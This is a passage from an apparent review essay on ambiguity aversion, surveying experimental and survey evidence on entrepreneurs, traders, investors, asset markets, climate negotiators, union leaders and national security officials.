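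Two large experiments then used real money. Holm and colleagues compared 700 chief executives from the Yangzi delta in China with 200 other people from the same region. They drew both groups at random from official registers, which was unusual in this field. The executives' firms were at least three years old and had at least ten employees. The researchers chose the region partly because incomes there were lower than in rich countries, so the prizes would matter more to participants.

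The executives did not differ from the other participants in their attitudes to risk or ambiguity, but they were more willing to enter a competition and to let a stranger, rather than a random device, decide how to divide money. Both choices depend on beliefs about other people as well as on attitudes.

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016) compared 2,288 entrepreneurs, managers and employees in the Netherlands. The entrepreneurs saw themselves as less risk averse than the others did. In choices with real payoffs, however, they stood out only for lower loss aversion (they gave less extra weight to losses compared with equal gains), and not for their attitudes to risk or ambiguity.

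Lower loss aversion could easily be mistaken for a tolerance of unknown odds. Suppose a venture has an even chance of gaining €150,000 or losing €100,000. Someone who counts losses double will turn it down, since 150 is less than 2 × 100. Someone who weights losses only 25% more than gains will accept, since 150 is more than 1.25 × 100. The two would choose differently even if they both knew the odds exactly, but an observer might conclude that the second person is comfortable with uncertainty.

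### Two kinds of entrepreneur

Åstebro and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had grouped together entrepreneurs whose work differs greatly. Someone opening a neighbourhood food truck can look at foot traffic and competitors' prices, and needs to change the menu or move when sales are poor. In contrast, someone developing a new kind of battery has much less information and may have to stick to one plan for years to keep investors. The researchers expected founders of the second kind to be less averse to ambiguity but also less responsive to changes in likelihood.

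They used legal form as a rough guide to ambition, because founders who want outside capital and fast growth usually incorporate. Their data came from the Dutch survey that used bets on the Amsterdam share index and ran in six waves between 2018 and 2021. The table shows average scores for people of working age, in standard deviations from the mean of a larger sample that included older people.

| | Employees | Unincorporated self-employed | Owners of incorporated firms |
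|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 970 | 74 | 18 |
| Ambiguity aversion | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.63 |
| Sensitivity to likelihood | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Risk aversion | −0.03 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

The researchers then estimated how each attitude was related to occupation, controlling for the other attitudes, optimism, cognitive skill, education, age, sex and family circumstances. A one standard deviation increase in ambiguity aversion was associated with a 1 percentage point lower probability of owning an incorporated firm. This is a large effect, since only 1.7% of the sample owned one, and it is more than half the size of the effect of risk aversion (1.7 percentage points). A one standard deviation increase in sensitivity was associated with a 2.2 percentage point higher probability of being self-employed, compared with an average of 7%.

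The difference in ambiguity aversion between owners and employees is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the sample has only 18 owners. The estimated gap is 0.64, with a plausible range from about 0.3 to nearly 1. In a larger sample that included older people and former owners, a one-standard-deviation increase in ambiguity aversion was associated with a fall of about a third in the probability of having owned an incorporated firm, compared with a fall of 59% in the main sample. The result also held for entrepreneurs whose workforce was growing, but not for employers as a group. These groups overlap, so the checks are not independent.

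The owners of incorporated firms were not less sensitive than employees, as the researchers had predicted. Their average sensitivity was higher than that of the self-employed, although the relation disappeared in the regression. Comparing the regression results for the two types of entrepreneur showed a significant difference in ambiguity aversion (p = 0.013) but not in sensitivity (p = 0.25). So there is some evidence that the self-employed respond more to changes in likelihood than employees do, but not that they respond more than the owners of incorporated firms, who have bigger ambitions.

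Hired managers resembled other employees in their attitudes to ambiguity. People who supervised at least one worker were less risk averse than those who supervised nobody, but neither ambiguity measure helped predict who supervised others. Any tolerance for unknown odds among people who run businesses was associated in this survey with owning a company rather than managing one.

The scores measure the Dutch owners' ambiguity aversion only relative to other people's, so they don't show that the owners liked unknown odds. Someone well below the average may still be slightly averse.

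### Why urns and share prices may give different answers

The Dutch owners looked unusual when they bet on share prices, while the Chinese executives and the entrepreneurs in Koudstaal and colleagues' experiment looked ordinary in tasks based on Ellsberg's urns. Åstebro and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to noise. Random error in a measure makes its relation to anything else look weaker. If half of the variation in people's scores is error, a simple regression will find an effect only about half as large as the true one. People may answer questions about urns more carelessly because urns have little to do with their lives.

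The share-index measure also used more answers from each person. It pooled two to six waves of answers, with bets on six events in each wave, so many of the errors would have cancelled out. The urn measure might have done better with as many questions.

Measurement error could explain the Chinese result only if it were severe. A comparison of 700 people with 200 will usually detect a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations, so error would have had to shrink a gap as large as the Dutch one by about two thirds for the study to miss it. Mixing different kinds of entrepreneur doesn't explain much of the result either, since all the Chinese executives ran established firms with employees.

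Another possibility is that the two tasks measure different attitudes. Owners of incorporated firms may feel more knowledgeable about the stock market than employees do, and the competence effect would then make them more willing to bet on it. The researchers controlled for financial numeracy, but not for how knowledgeable people felt. However, they cite work by Hans-Martin von Gaudecker and co-authors on the same survey panel, which found that people's attitudes were largely the same for bets on share prices and on climate change. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to the stock market.

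The Dutch survey's two estimates may not conflict either. With the urn measure, an increase of one standard deviation in ambiguity aversion was associated with a 0.2 percentage point lower probability of owning an incorporated firm, with a margin of error from 0.8 points lower to 0.4 points higher. With the share-index measure and no other controls, the probability was 1.1 points lower, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 1.9 points lower. Both ranges include a true effect of 0.5 points lower.

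Neither task involves betting on one's own company, which is the bet that matters most to an entrepreneur. Entrepreneurs cannot influence the Amsterdam share index, and most have no special knowledge of it.

### Confidence and market entry

*Overconfidence and Entrepreneurial Choice under Ambiguity* (Shyti, 2013) cites figures showing that about half of new businesses fail within two years. Researchers have often blamed overconfidence. In an experiment by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, more people entered a market when profits depended on skill than when they depended on chance, and too many entered for all of them to make money. Philipp Koellinger and co-authors found that people just starting a business were more confident in their ability to run one than established entrepreneurs were, and that overconfidence was associated with lower rates of business survival.

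In *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior*, people who took a hard test were overconfident, and they also liked betting on themselves. If researchers record only who enters a market, they will attribute both influences to overconfidence.

Shyti describes two earlier attempts to study these influences together. In one, participants bet on their own performance, which made it impossible to separate the influences. The other measured them independently and found no relation between them.

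Shyti's own experiment changed people's confidence and then measured their attitude to ambiguity in an unrelated task. The 40 participants were executives on an entrepreneurship course at the French business school HEC Paris. Nearly all had more than ten years' work experience, and 43% had owned a business. In the morning, each took an easy, medium or hard trivia quiz, and they later received feedback meant to leave them overconfident, neutral or underconfident.

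In the afternoon, they made 12 investment decisions. In each, they compared an investment whose chance of success lay somewhere in a range, such as 25% to 75%, with a series of investments whose chances were known. These comparisons gave a matching probability for each range. Shyti expressed the result as a weight on the worst case. A weight of 0.5 means a person treats the range like its midpoint, and a higher weight indicates ambiguity aversion.

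| Quiz and feedback | Weight on the worst case | Matching probability for a range of 25% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz, high score | 0.46 | 52% |
| Medium quiz, average score | 0.53 | 48% |
| Hard quiz, low score | 0.49 | 50.5% |

The last column converts the average weights into matching probabilities. Success in a trivia quiz seems to have made people slightly ambiguity seeking about investments unrelated to trivia. If so, confidence can affect market entry by changing people's attitude to unknown odds as well as their estimate of their own chances of success.

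But the effect is small, and each group had only about 13 people. As Shyti acknowledges, good feedback may also have made participants more optimistic about where in the range the true chance lay. That would be a change of belief. The chance of success came from a random draw within the range, so participants who took every value to be equally likely were facing compound risk, not ambiguity.

Shyti also reports that confidence made people more sensitive to likelihood. When the midpoint of the range rose by 10 percentage points, the matching probability rose by 9.8 points in the overconfident group but by only 4.4 in the neutral one. But it also rose by 9.3 points in the underconfident group, so confidence cannot fully explain the difference. The estimates for the neutral group also imply that its members treated a range centred on 25% like a known 36%, although Shyti describes the group as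 neutral towards ambiguity at that level.

### What company spending can show

Company accounts record decisions with far more at stake than those in any experiment. *The Impact of Ambiguity on Managerial Investment and Cash Holdings* (2017) points out that standard finance theory assumes managers know enough to judge how a project's possible payoffs are distributed, which is often untrue for research and development.

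In *Innovation Under Ambiguity and Risk*, Coiculescu, Izhakian and Ravid (2023) treat spending on innovation as buying an option, because a company that has done the research can later decide whether to invest further. Risk can make such an option more valuable, since the company can abandon the failures and keep the successes. The researchers used share returns to measure the ambiguity each company faced, separately from the volatility of its shares.

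Companies that faced more ambiguity spent less on research and development and had fewer patents and patent citations. The effect was stronger in high-tech firms. Companies that faced more risk spent more on research, but also had fewer patents and citations. The contrast in research spending suggests that risk and ambiguity affect companies differently, as one would expect if the people who control the budget are ambiguity averse.

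Cuts in research when ambiguity rises do not prove that managers dislike ambiguity. The measure comes from share prices, so it describes what investors face, not what a manager thinks about a particular project. Investors who dislike ambiguity may make it more expensive for the company to raise money, and even a manager who is neutral towards ambiguity would then cut research. Ambiguity may also rise when a company's prospects get worse.

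Managers' attitudes to ambiguity are hard to infer from their decisions, because different combinations of belief and attitude can lead to the same decision. Suppose a project costs $30 million and pays $100 million if it succeeds. One manager thinks the chance of success is 40% but, being ambiguity averse, treats it like a known 30%. Another thinks the chance is 30% and is ambiguity neutral. If both care only about the expected return when the odds are known, both are just willing to invest, and the company's accounts will look the same.

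Experimenters solve this problem with belief hedges, in which people bet both for and against an event. Companies rarely make the second bet. A firm that spends $30 million launching a product does not also reveal what it would pay for a claim that pays out if the product fails.

Even the direction of the effect can be unclear. Åstebro and colleagues describe a model by Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki in which a person searches for a business opportunity. If returns become more variable but the odds are known, the person searches for longer, hoping for something better. If the odds become ambiguous, the person stops sooner and accepts a less valuable opportunity, because the worst case for continuing the search looks worse. A founder who rushes into a mediocre venture may therefore be ambiguity averse, even though the decision looks bold.

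Some surveys avoid part of the problem by asking managers for probabilities and letting them give a range. Rüdiger Bachmann and co-authors use such evidence to distinguish "Bayesian" firms, which work with a single probability, from "Knightian" firms, which do not. From a range, researchers can learn how much ambiguity a manager perceives, which they can't learn from accounts, but not the manager's attitude to it. Two managers may both put the chance of success at 20% to 40%, yet one may plan for 20% and the other for 30%. To identify their attitudes, researchers would also need to know how each manager acts on the range.

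### Selection or experience?

If the owners of incorporated firms really are less ambiguity averse, they may have been so before they started, or running a company may have changed them. Åstebro and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They found that aversion hardly varied with years in business, though this result rests on very few owners. They also cite evidence that people's ambiguity attitudes are fairly stable over time, which makes a large effect of experience less likely.

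Their larger sample included 40 people who had owned an incorporated firm at some point, with an average ambiguity aversion of −0.40. If the 18 current owners of working age are among them, the other 22, who were older or had given up their firms, averaged only about −0.21. This difference may reflect selection, if the more averse owners left sooner, or experience, if people's tolerance of ambiguity fades once they no longer run a company. Age could also play a part, and the difference between the two groups is only borderline statistically significant.

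Selection can also hide a difference. The Chinese executives had all been in business for at least three years. If the founders most comfortable with unknown odds took on the most uncertain ventures, many of them would have failed before anyone could survey them. The survivors could then look much like everyone else, even if people who start companies differ from the general population.

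## Do financial professionals and investors avoid ambiguity?

Unlike founders, who commit to a company for years, investors who dislike unknown odds can sell at any time or keep their money in a savings account. People who own shares are therefore a selected group, and professional traders even more so. Traders also learn quickly from their gains and losses whether they were right. If selection and experience produce people who treat unknown odds like known ones, professional traders should be among them.

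### Professional traders

In *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996) had professional options traders price bets with known odds and bets on the future values of various shares. The second task resembled the traders' daily work, because an option's payout depends on a later share price.

The traders priced bets with known odds at their expected value, but their prices for bets on shares were inconsistent. An event added more to a bet's price when it made an impossible win possible, or a possible win certain, than when it only made a possible win more likely.

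Suppose a trader pays $30 for a bet that wins $100 if a share ends the month between $40 and $45, $30 for the same bet on $45 to $50, and $45 for a bet that covers both ranges. Someone could sell this trader the two narrow bets for $60, buy the wide one for $45 and keep $15 whatever happens to the share.

This is insensitivity rather than ambiguity aversion, and the traders showed no sign of insensitivity when they knew the odds. Fox and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the traders judged probabilities. The probabilities they gave to the parts of an event added up to more than the probability they gave to the whole. If this explanation is right, the traders misjudged the odds but set sensible prices given those judgements. A belief hedge would also count that misjudgement as insensitivity, because the method assumes that a person's probabilities add up to 100%.

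Hardly anyone has measured the ambiguity attitudes of traders, fund managers or bankers with real money at stake. About a decade after the options study, agricultural economists counted only two experiments with professional futures and options traders. One was the options study, and the other, with 54 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, was about how people evaluate gains and losses over time.

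More is known about financial professionals' attitudes to risk than about their attitudes to ambiguity. *Higher Order Risk Attitudes of Financial Experts* (2022) compared 173 traders, analysts and other financial industry staff with students and with a representative sample of the population. The experts were more risk seeking than either group. This doesn't show that they like unknown odds, because attitudes to risk and to ambiguity were not significantly correlated in Kocher and colleagues' experiment.

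Tests with known odds may also be unnatural for traders. In an experiment on valuing options, the correct price did not depend on the probability that the underlying asset would rise. Professional traders' valuations varied less with that probability than students' did, but the professionals performed worse overall. The researchers suggested that traders rarely see exact probabilities at work and so price by intuition.

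### Dutch investors and four assets

Private investors have received more attention. In spring 2018, researchers used belief hedges to measure the ambiguity attitudes of 295 Dutch people who owned shares, funds, bonds or options. Few were experts, and only 55% could name a listed company whose shares they were familiar with. The others answered questions about Philips, the electronics company.

The investors bet on how four assets would perform over one month, for a prize of €15. For the two share indices, the events were a fall of at least 4%, a rise of at least 4% and anything in between. The cut-offs were 8% for the single company and 30% for Bitcoin.

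| Asset | Ambiguity aversion (b) | Insensitivity (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar company | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amsterdam share index | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| World share index | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Bitcoin | 0.17 | 0.75 |

The figures for a leave out the third or so of scores that fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

Investors who were averse to ambiguity about one asset tended to be averse to it about the others (correlations of 0.62 to 0.74). The correlations for a were lower (0.35 to 0.55). If a measures perceived ambiguity, as it does under the weighted rule, each investor dislikes ambiguity about equally for every asset but perceives more in some assets than others.

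About 58% of the investors were averse to ambiguity, 30% sought it and 12% were close to neutral. With all scores included, the aversion index b averaged 0.18 and the insensitivity index a averaged 0.79. Someone with these scores would prefer unknown odds to equivalent known odds whenever they believed the chance of a gain was below about 39%. Some of the insensitivity may be inattention, as with the physicians.

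Investors who knew more about finance perceived less ambiguity but were not significantly less averse to it. The competence effect was weak here too. Investors were less averse to betting on a familiar company than on the world index, but naming a familiar company did not significantly affect their aversion.

People who perceived less ambiguity about an asset were more likely to own it. Ambiguity may deter buyers, but people also learn about what they own, and the relation weakened once the researchers controlled for education and financial literacy. Investors who were more averse to ambiguity were less likely to hold Bitcoin, but that result is based on about seven cryptocurrency owners.

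The researchers also surveyed 230 people who owned no financial assets. These people were more insensitive than the investors but no more ambiguity averse on average, so the survey provides little evidence that ambiguity aversion keeps people out of the market. But individual scores varied so much that samples of this size could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 in b.

### Four types of people

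A larger survey did find a link between ambiguity aversion and investment. In *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025) analysed bets on the Amsterdam index by 2,177 people who made their household's financial decisions. The bets came from the same six survey waves that Åstebro and colleagues used to compare entrepreneurs with employees. They estimated each person's aversion, insensitivity and tendency to make random errors, then used an algorithm to group people with similar scores.

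The last three columns of the table show how often a person of each type would choose a bet with unknown odds over one with known odds if they believed the chances of winning were the same. The table converts the values from von Gaudecker and colleagues, who report half of b.

| Type | Share of people | b | a | Chooses unknown odds at 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neutral | 30% | 0.00 | 0.28 | 70% | 50% | 31% |
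| Ambiguity averse | 27% | 0.30 | 0.71 | 58% | 15% | 1% |
| Ambiguity seeking | 23% | −0.11 | 0.64 | 93% | 64% | 24% |
| Erratic | 20% | 0.08 | 0.47 | 60% | 45% | 30% |

Believed likelihood affects the choice as much as type does. Even the ambiguity-averse type usually takes the unknown odds when the believed likelihood is 25%, and even the ambiguity-seeking type usually avoids them when it is 75%. The averse type switches from taking the unknown odds to avoiding them at about 29%, and the seeking type at about 58%.

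The near-neutral group was the best educated and most numerate, and the erratic group was the oldest and least numerate. The number of groups was partly the researchers' choice. With three groups instead of four, the ambiguity seekers no longer form their own group, and most of them join the near-neutral group.

People's scores in the first three waves correlated only weakly with their scores in the last three, at 0.25 for aversion and 0.36 for insensitivity. Most of the instability appears to be measurement error. To correct for it, the researchers used a person's score in one wave to predict the score in a second, and used only the predicted part to explain the score in a third. The corrected figures were at least 0.95 for both attitudes. The correction assumes that errors in different waves are unrelated, so someone who misunderstands the task in the same way every time would wrongly look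 stable.

In November 2019, participants also bet on how warm the coming winter would be. After a similar correction, aversion carried over fully from shares to climate (a coefficient of 1.04), but insensitivity only partly carried over (0.60). The physicians who bet on COVID-19 and on shares also had the same average aversion to both. Source preference may still matter in fields where people feel expert, since few participants are likely to have had special knowledge of share indices or winter temperatures.

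Aversion and insensitivity were both slightly higher in May 2020, soon after the pandemic had shaken the stock market, but the increases were temporary.

The ambiguity-averse group was 23 percentage points less likely than the near-neutral group to own risky assets such as shares and funds. The gap was still 8 points after the researchers adjusted for wealth, education, numeracy, risk aversion and other characteristics. The ambiguity-seeking group was no more likely than the near-neutral group to own risky assets, and the two groups did not differ significantly after the same adjustments.

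The ambiguity indices suggest this is because near-neutral and ambiguity-seeking people behave almost identically when a gain is fairly likely. The Amsterdam stock index rose in 63% of six-month periods from 1999 to 2019. A near-neutral person who believed in that 63% chance would treat it like a known 59% chance, an ambiguity-seeking person would treat it like 60%, and an ambiguity-averse person like 39%.

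### Why prices may not show aversion

A widespread dislike of ambiguity need not lower market prices, because people can trade on one another's attitudes. Füllbrunn, Rau and Weitzel (2014), in *Does ambiguity aversion survive in experimental asset markets?*, report that most experimental markets have shown little or no ambiguity aversion. They argue that ambiguity attitudes affect prices only if they are strong enough among the participants, and that the effect also depends on the feedback traders get from the market. In an earlier version, *Do ambiguity effects survive in experimental asset markets?*, they had people trade bets based on Ellsberg's urns in a double auction, where traders post and accept offers continuously, and in a call market, where orders are collected and settled together.

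One reason prices may not show aversion is that averse people stay out. Suppose an asset pays $100 if an event happens, everyone believes the chance is 50%, and everyone would value the asset at $50 if the odds were known. Someone with the indices of the averse type has a matching probability of 35% for the event and 35% for its complement. This person will

- buy the asset if it costs less than $35
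- bet against it if it costs more than $65, because betting against it then costs less than $35
- do nothing at any price in between.

The width of this gap is b times the prize, here 0.30 × $100 = $30. A neutral trader (b = 0) has no gap, and so buys just below $50 and sells just above it. If there are enough neutral traders, the price stays at $50 and the ambiguity-averse traders hold nothing. An observer who saw only the price would conclude that nobody minded the ambiguity, so it helps to look at holdings too. *Ambiguity and Asset Prices* (Bossaerts, Ghirardato and colleagues, 2006) does this, starting from the premise that attitudes to ambiguity differ.

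With long shots, by contrast, ambiguity keeps none of the investor types out of the market. If everyone puts the chance of a payout at 10%, the asset has an expected value of $10, but the indices imply that the near-neutral type would pay about $21, the ambiguity-averse type $23 and the ambiguity-seeking type $41. These figures are based on €20 bets on a share index, so they are only a rough guide to larger stakes.

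### A market in which ambiguity lowered prices

Li, Ockenfels and Wilde (2021), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Price Formation and Trading Behavior in Financial Markets*, found lower prices under ambiguity. They placed 98 people, mostly students in Frankfurt, in 14 markets of seven traders. The asset paid out if a white ball was drawn from an urn containing 40 white balls out of 100. Traders knew the number of white balls in four markets but not in the other ten. Trading ran for 15 periods with a draw after each, so traders in the ambiguous markets could gradually learn about the urn. The four markets with known odds reused the draws from four of the ambiguous markets.

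The median price was about 5 lower under ambiguity, on a scale where a white ball paid 100. Traders also made fewer offers and fewer trades, and the gap between the best buy and sell offers was wider, as expected if ambiguity-averse traders hold back. Prices were no more volatile. Someone who thought white and black equally likely would have valued the ambiguous asset at 50 and the known one at 40, so that belief cannot explain the lower prices. Suspicion of the experimenters might explain them, because the experimenters chose the winning colour, but ambiguity still lowered prices after the researchers allowed for traders' estimated beliefs and attitudes.

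Under ambiguity, prices were mostly below what the median trader's own beliefs and attitudes implied, so the traders most willing to buy did not set the price. They may have lacked the money, because each trader started with five units of the asset and only enough cash to buy about three more at their expected value, and nobody could borrow. At that price, the three most willing traders in a market could have bought only ten of the other four traders' 20 units. But with only four markets to compare, the size of the price difference is uncertain.

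The experiment also gives some reason to doubt the evidence from company spending. Researchers often estimate ambiguity from market prices, as Coiculescu and colleagues did with share returns in their study of research budgets. Li, Ockenfels and Wilde tested two such measures and found that neither was related to the amount of ambiguity implied by traders' stated beliefs. But they had only 30 observations, from ten small markets, so the measures may work better with real share prices.

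### When one bidder is enough

The share of people who seek ambiguity matters more where a single bidder can decide the outcome, as in an auction for a drilling licence. Participants in the Dutch survey were averse to ambiguity on average, but 23% sought it. If ten bidders were drawn at random from that survey, there would be a 93% chance that at least one was an ambiguity seeker. The average attitude in a field may therefore be a poor guide to how its boldest members will act.

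This reasoning holds only if the boldest bidder has enough money to act alone, which the traders in Frankfurt did not. It also applies less in some markets, where sceptics can bet against an asset and push its price down, something losing bidders for a licence cannot do. A high bid also does not prove that the bidder likes ambiguity, because the winner may have the most optimistic estimate of what the licence is worth.

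## Are officials, negotiators and politicians ambiguity averse?

Officials gamble with other people's money and lives, and few of them have time for laboratory experiments. The main evidence on their attitude to ambiguity comes from the UN climate conference held in Paris in December 2015. Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, interviewed 80 participants there, from 49 countries. Forty-three were negotiators, three of whom headed their delegations. The other 37 were mostly researchers and representatives of non-governmental organisations. (*Ellsberg Re-revisited* was an early version of this study, so it is not separate evidence.)

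### Four urns in Paris

The participants considered bets on four urns of red and black balls:

- The known urn held 50 balls of each colour.
- The coin-toss urn held 100 balls of a single colour, and a fair coin decided which.
- The expert urn held an unknown number of balls. One expert said they were all red, and another said they were all black.
- The unknown urn held 100 balls in an undisclosed mix, as in Ellsberg's example.

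Participants compared the known urn with each of the others. They picked a colour to bet on in each urn and then said which urn they preferred, or that they were indifferent. A winning bet paid €50, but only one participant in 50 would play for real money. At Bocconi University in Milan, 189 students made the same choices for a €15 prize, and the researchers paid each of them for one choice.

| Compared with the known urn | Policymakers: averse | Neutral | Seeking | Students: averse | Neutral | Seeking |
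|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown urn | 46 | 22 | 12 | 133 | 39 | 17 |
| Expert urn | 41 | 23 | 16 | 118 | 59 | 12 |
| Coin-toss urn | 24 | 41 | 15 | 33 | 134 | 22 |

In the first row, 57.5% of the policymakers were ambiguity averse, 27.5% neutral and 15% seeking, compared with 70.4%, 20.6% and 9% of the students. With only 80 policymakers, the true share who are averse could plausibly be from about 47% to 68%. But averse policymakers outnumbered ambiguity seekers by almost four to one, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

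The policymakers were less often ambiguity averse than the students, although the difference is only just significant at the 5% level. Bocconi University nevertheless announced that the two groups had behaved alike. Two thirds of the students had taken classes on decisions under uncertainty, so a lack of training does not explain why so many of them avoided the urn with unknown contents.

### Two experts and a coin toss

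The researchers included the other two urns to test whether ambiguity aversion comes from poor arithmetic, the question that also prompted the experiment with actuaries. The coin-toss urn and the expert urn have the same structure, since each seems to be either all red or all black. The coin gives each possibility a known 50% chance, but nobody says how likely each expert is to be right. Someone who avoids the unknown urn because two-stage problems are confusing should therefore dislike both of these urns, while someone who dislikes unknown odds should dislike only the expert urn.

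Attitudes to the unknown urn were more closely related to attitudes to the expert urn than to attitudes to the coin-toss urn. Of the 80 policymakers, 57 had the same attitude to the unknown and expert urns, compared with about 32 expected by chance, and 42 had the same attitude to the unknown and coin-toss urns, compared with 27 expected by chance. Of the 189 students, 126 had matching attitudes for the expert urn, compared with 96 expected by chance, and 57 did for the coin-toss urn, barely more than the 53 expected.

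Berger and Bosetti also used both attitudes together to predict who was neutral towards the unknown urn. Only the attitude to the expert urn had a significant effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the expert urn is itself ambiguous, and someone's reaction to one ambiguous urn should predict their reaction to another whatever the cause. Some participants may also have ignored the experts, which would have made the expert urn just another unknown urn to them. The instructions said both experts had excellent track records, which is hard to believe when they contradict each other completely.

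People may also react to disagreement itself. *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, a brain-imaging experiment, found that conflicting information affected choices differently from ambiguous information.

The better evidence comes from the 22 policymakers who avoided the unknown urn but were indifferent between the coin-toss urn and the known one. They could evidently work out a 50% chance, and they still wanted known odds. They make up almost half of the 46 ambiguity-averse policymakers. Comparing groups of policymakers also helps:

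| Group | Number | Not neutral to the unknown urn | Indifferent between coin-toss and known urns | Not neutral to the unknown urn, but indifferent between the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiators | 43 | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| Non-negotiators | 37 | 28 | 26 | 17 |
| From OECD countries | 42 | 30 | 31 | 20 |
| From other countries | 36 | 27 | 10 | 4 |
| More quantitatively skilled | 39 | 31 | 26 | 19 |
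| Less quantitatively skilled | 40 | 27 | 14 | 5 |

People from countries in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, were over twice as likely as others to treat the coin-toss urn like the known one, yet about as likely to react to the unknown urn. If failing to handle the coin toss caused people to react to ambiguity, the OECD group would have contained many more neutral people than the other group.

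But the case for a preference is weakest for the negotiators, who have the most influence on policy. Of the 30 negotiators who were not neutral towards ambiguity, 23 also treated the coin-toss urn differently from the known one. The same cause could explain both reactions. Some of the 23 may have answered carelessly, and some may have distrusted the coin or the experimenters. The cause need not be trouble with arithmetic, since it takes almost none to see that a coin gives each colour an even chance.

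The measure of quantitative skill has a similar problem. It recorded how closely participants' temperature forecasts matched those of climate models, so a negotiator who understood the models but disagreed with them would have counted as less skilled.

### What the urns left out

Berger and Bosetti define policymakers broadly, as anyone who takes part in consultation and negotiations. This includes researchers and campaigners in a delegation, who may influence a policy without choosing one. The participants also volunteered, and they had little to gain, since someone with a 1-in-50 chance of being drawn for payment and an even chance of winning €50 could expect about €0.50.

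All the bets offered an even chance of a gain and no risk of a loss, although climate talks are mostly about avoiding losses. People often prefer unknown odds when a gain is unlikely. Some of the 46 ambiguity-averse policymakers might have done the same, but the experiment cannot show how many because it included no such bets.

Urns may also be a poor guide to attitudes toward real events. Lotito, Maffioletti and Santoni (2023), in *Testing Source Influence on Ambiguity Reaction*, used belief hedges with 133 students in Rome, who bet on an Ellsberg urn and on either COVID-19 cases, government bond yields or football. Students were generally more averse to the urn than to the real events, but less sensitive to likelihood when betting on those events. If policymakers are similar, the Paris urns overstate their aversion to real uncertainty and do not measure their insensitivity to likelihood,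 which makes people take long shots.

### How negotiators treated forecasts

An official who doesn't act on experts' odds may distrust the experts rather than dislike ambiguity. *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, a companion study by Bosetti, Weber and colleagues at the same conference, suggests that such distrust is common. The researchers surveyed 217 policymakers, more than half of them active negotiators and eight of them heads of delegation, and compared them with 140 European MBA students who had trained to represent countries in a mock negotiation.

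Participants first gave probabilities for four ranges of warming by 2100, from less than 2°C to more than 4°C, given the emission cuts countries had pledged. They then saw the main climate models' predictions for a particular emissions path and gave new probabilities for that path.

Of the policymakers, 19% adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, 61% moved towards them and 18% did not change any of their four answers. On average, the policymakers' second answers remained closer to their first answers than to the models' forecasts. The students started from similar beliefs but ended closer to the forecasts, and 25% adopted them almost exactly. Negotiators stayed further from the forecasts than the other policymakers did.

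Bosetti and colleagues offer several explanations for why policymakers stuck closer to their first answers. Policymakers were more confident in those answers than students were (a median of 5 versus 4 on a seven-point scale). Negotiators may have been reluctant to give an answer that differed from their country's position. Some policymakers may also have misread the question and allowed for the chance that emissions would follow a different path, in which case staying closer to their first answers was reasonable.

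How the researchers presented the forecasts also mattered. Some policymakers saw only the average and the range that covered 90% of the predictions, while others also saw a dot for each model's prediction. Those who saw the dots generally moved closer to the forecasts. Seeing the models' disagreement in more detail therefore did not deter policymakers, and may have made the forecasts more persuasive. The added detail made no significant difference to the students.

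None of this measures attitudes to ambiguity. Researchers could partly separate these attitudes from distrust of the experts by asking officials for their own probabilities. But in Paris, only 18% of the policymakers initially gave probabilities that added up to 100%, and the researchers had to rescale the other answers.

### Trade union leaders

Maffioletti and Santoni (2005), in *Do Trade Union Leaders Violate Subjective Expected Utility?*, studied another group of experienced negotiators, Italian trade union delegates and leaders. The unionists priced bets on games of chance, Ellsberg's urns, a fictional election, and the then-upcoming 1999 European Parliament elections in Italy and the UK.

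On average, the union leaders priced bets with known odds at their expected value, but their prices for ambiguous bets did not fit any consistent set of probabilities. The options traders likewise priced known odds accurately but were inconsistent about shares. Berger and Bosetti cite the study among those that found widespread ambiguity aversion outside universities. But the leaders' reactions depended on whether the bet was on an urn or an election, whether the election was real or fictional, and whether the bet concerned Italy or the UK. Negotiators' attitudes may therefore differ too much between the subjects they negotiate about for a single figure to describe them.

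### Words and numbers in national security

American intelligence analysts often describe odds in words such as "likely". Critics of numerical estimates fear that numbers look more reliable than they are and so make officials too ready to act. If officials are ambiguity averse and treat a number as a known probability, numbers should increase their support for risky operations.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges. Most were officers around the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. The officials read about a possible hostage rescue, drone strike or programme of aid to local forces, and rated their support for it from 1 to 7. Half the versions gave the odds in words and half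 in percentages.

Giving officials numbers instead of words did not increase their support for the operations. Among the 208 officials who considered all three operations, average support was 0.10 points lower with numbers, a difference that was not significant. Among the other 199, who saw only one version of the hostage rescue, support was 4.52 with numbers and 5.33 with words. They were also more willing to wait for further information when given numbers (4.11 against 3.14).

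This may not be evidence against ambiguity aversion, because the words and the numbers probably gave officials different beliefs about the chance of success. In the version with words, the hostages were "likely" to be at the compound and, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive. The researchers converted these phrases into 65% and 80%, which gives a 52% chance of success. Friedman and colleagues cite a review of how people usually interpret such words, in which the averages were 69% and 85%, which gives a 59% chance.

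The gap is wider for the chance of harming civilians, which the analysts called "unlikely". The researchers' scale divided the range from 0 to 100% into seven equal parts, so "unlikely" became about 35%, but people usually take it to mean about 16%. Officials who read the numbers may have been more cautious simply because the operation looked worse. The numbers were also not known odds, since both versions stressed that the analysts' judgements were subjective and rested on incomplete information.

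In a second experiment, 208 of the officials estimated probabilities themselves. Those who used percentages gave more extreme answers than those who used words, and their errors were on average 14% larger by the usual measure of forecasting accuracy. Most of the difference came from the least accurate officials.

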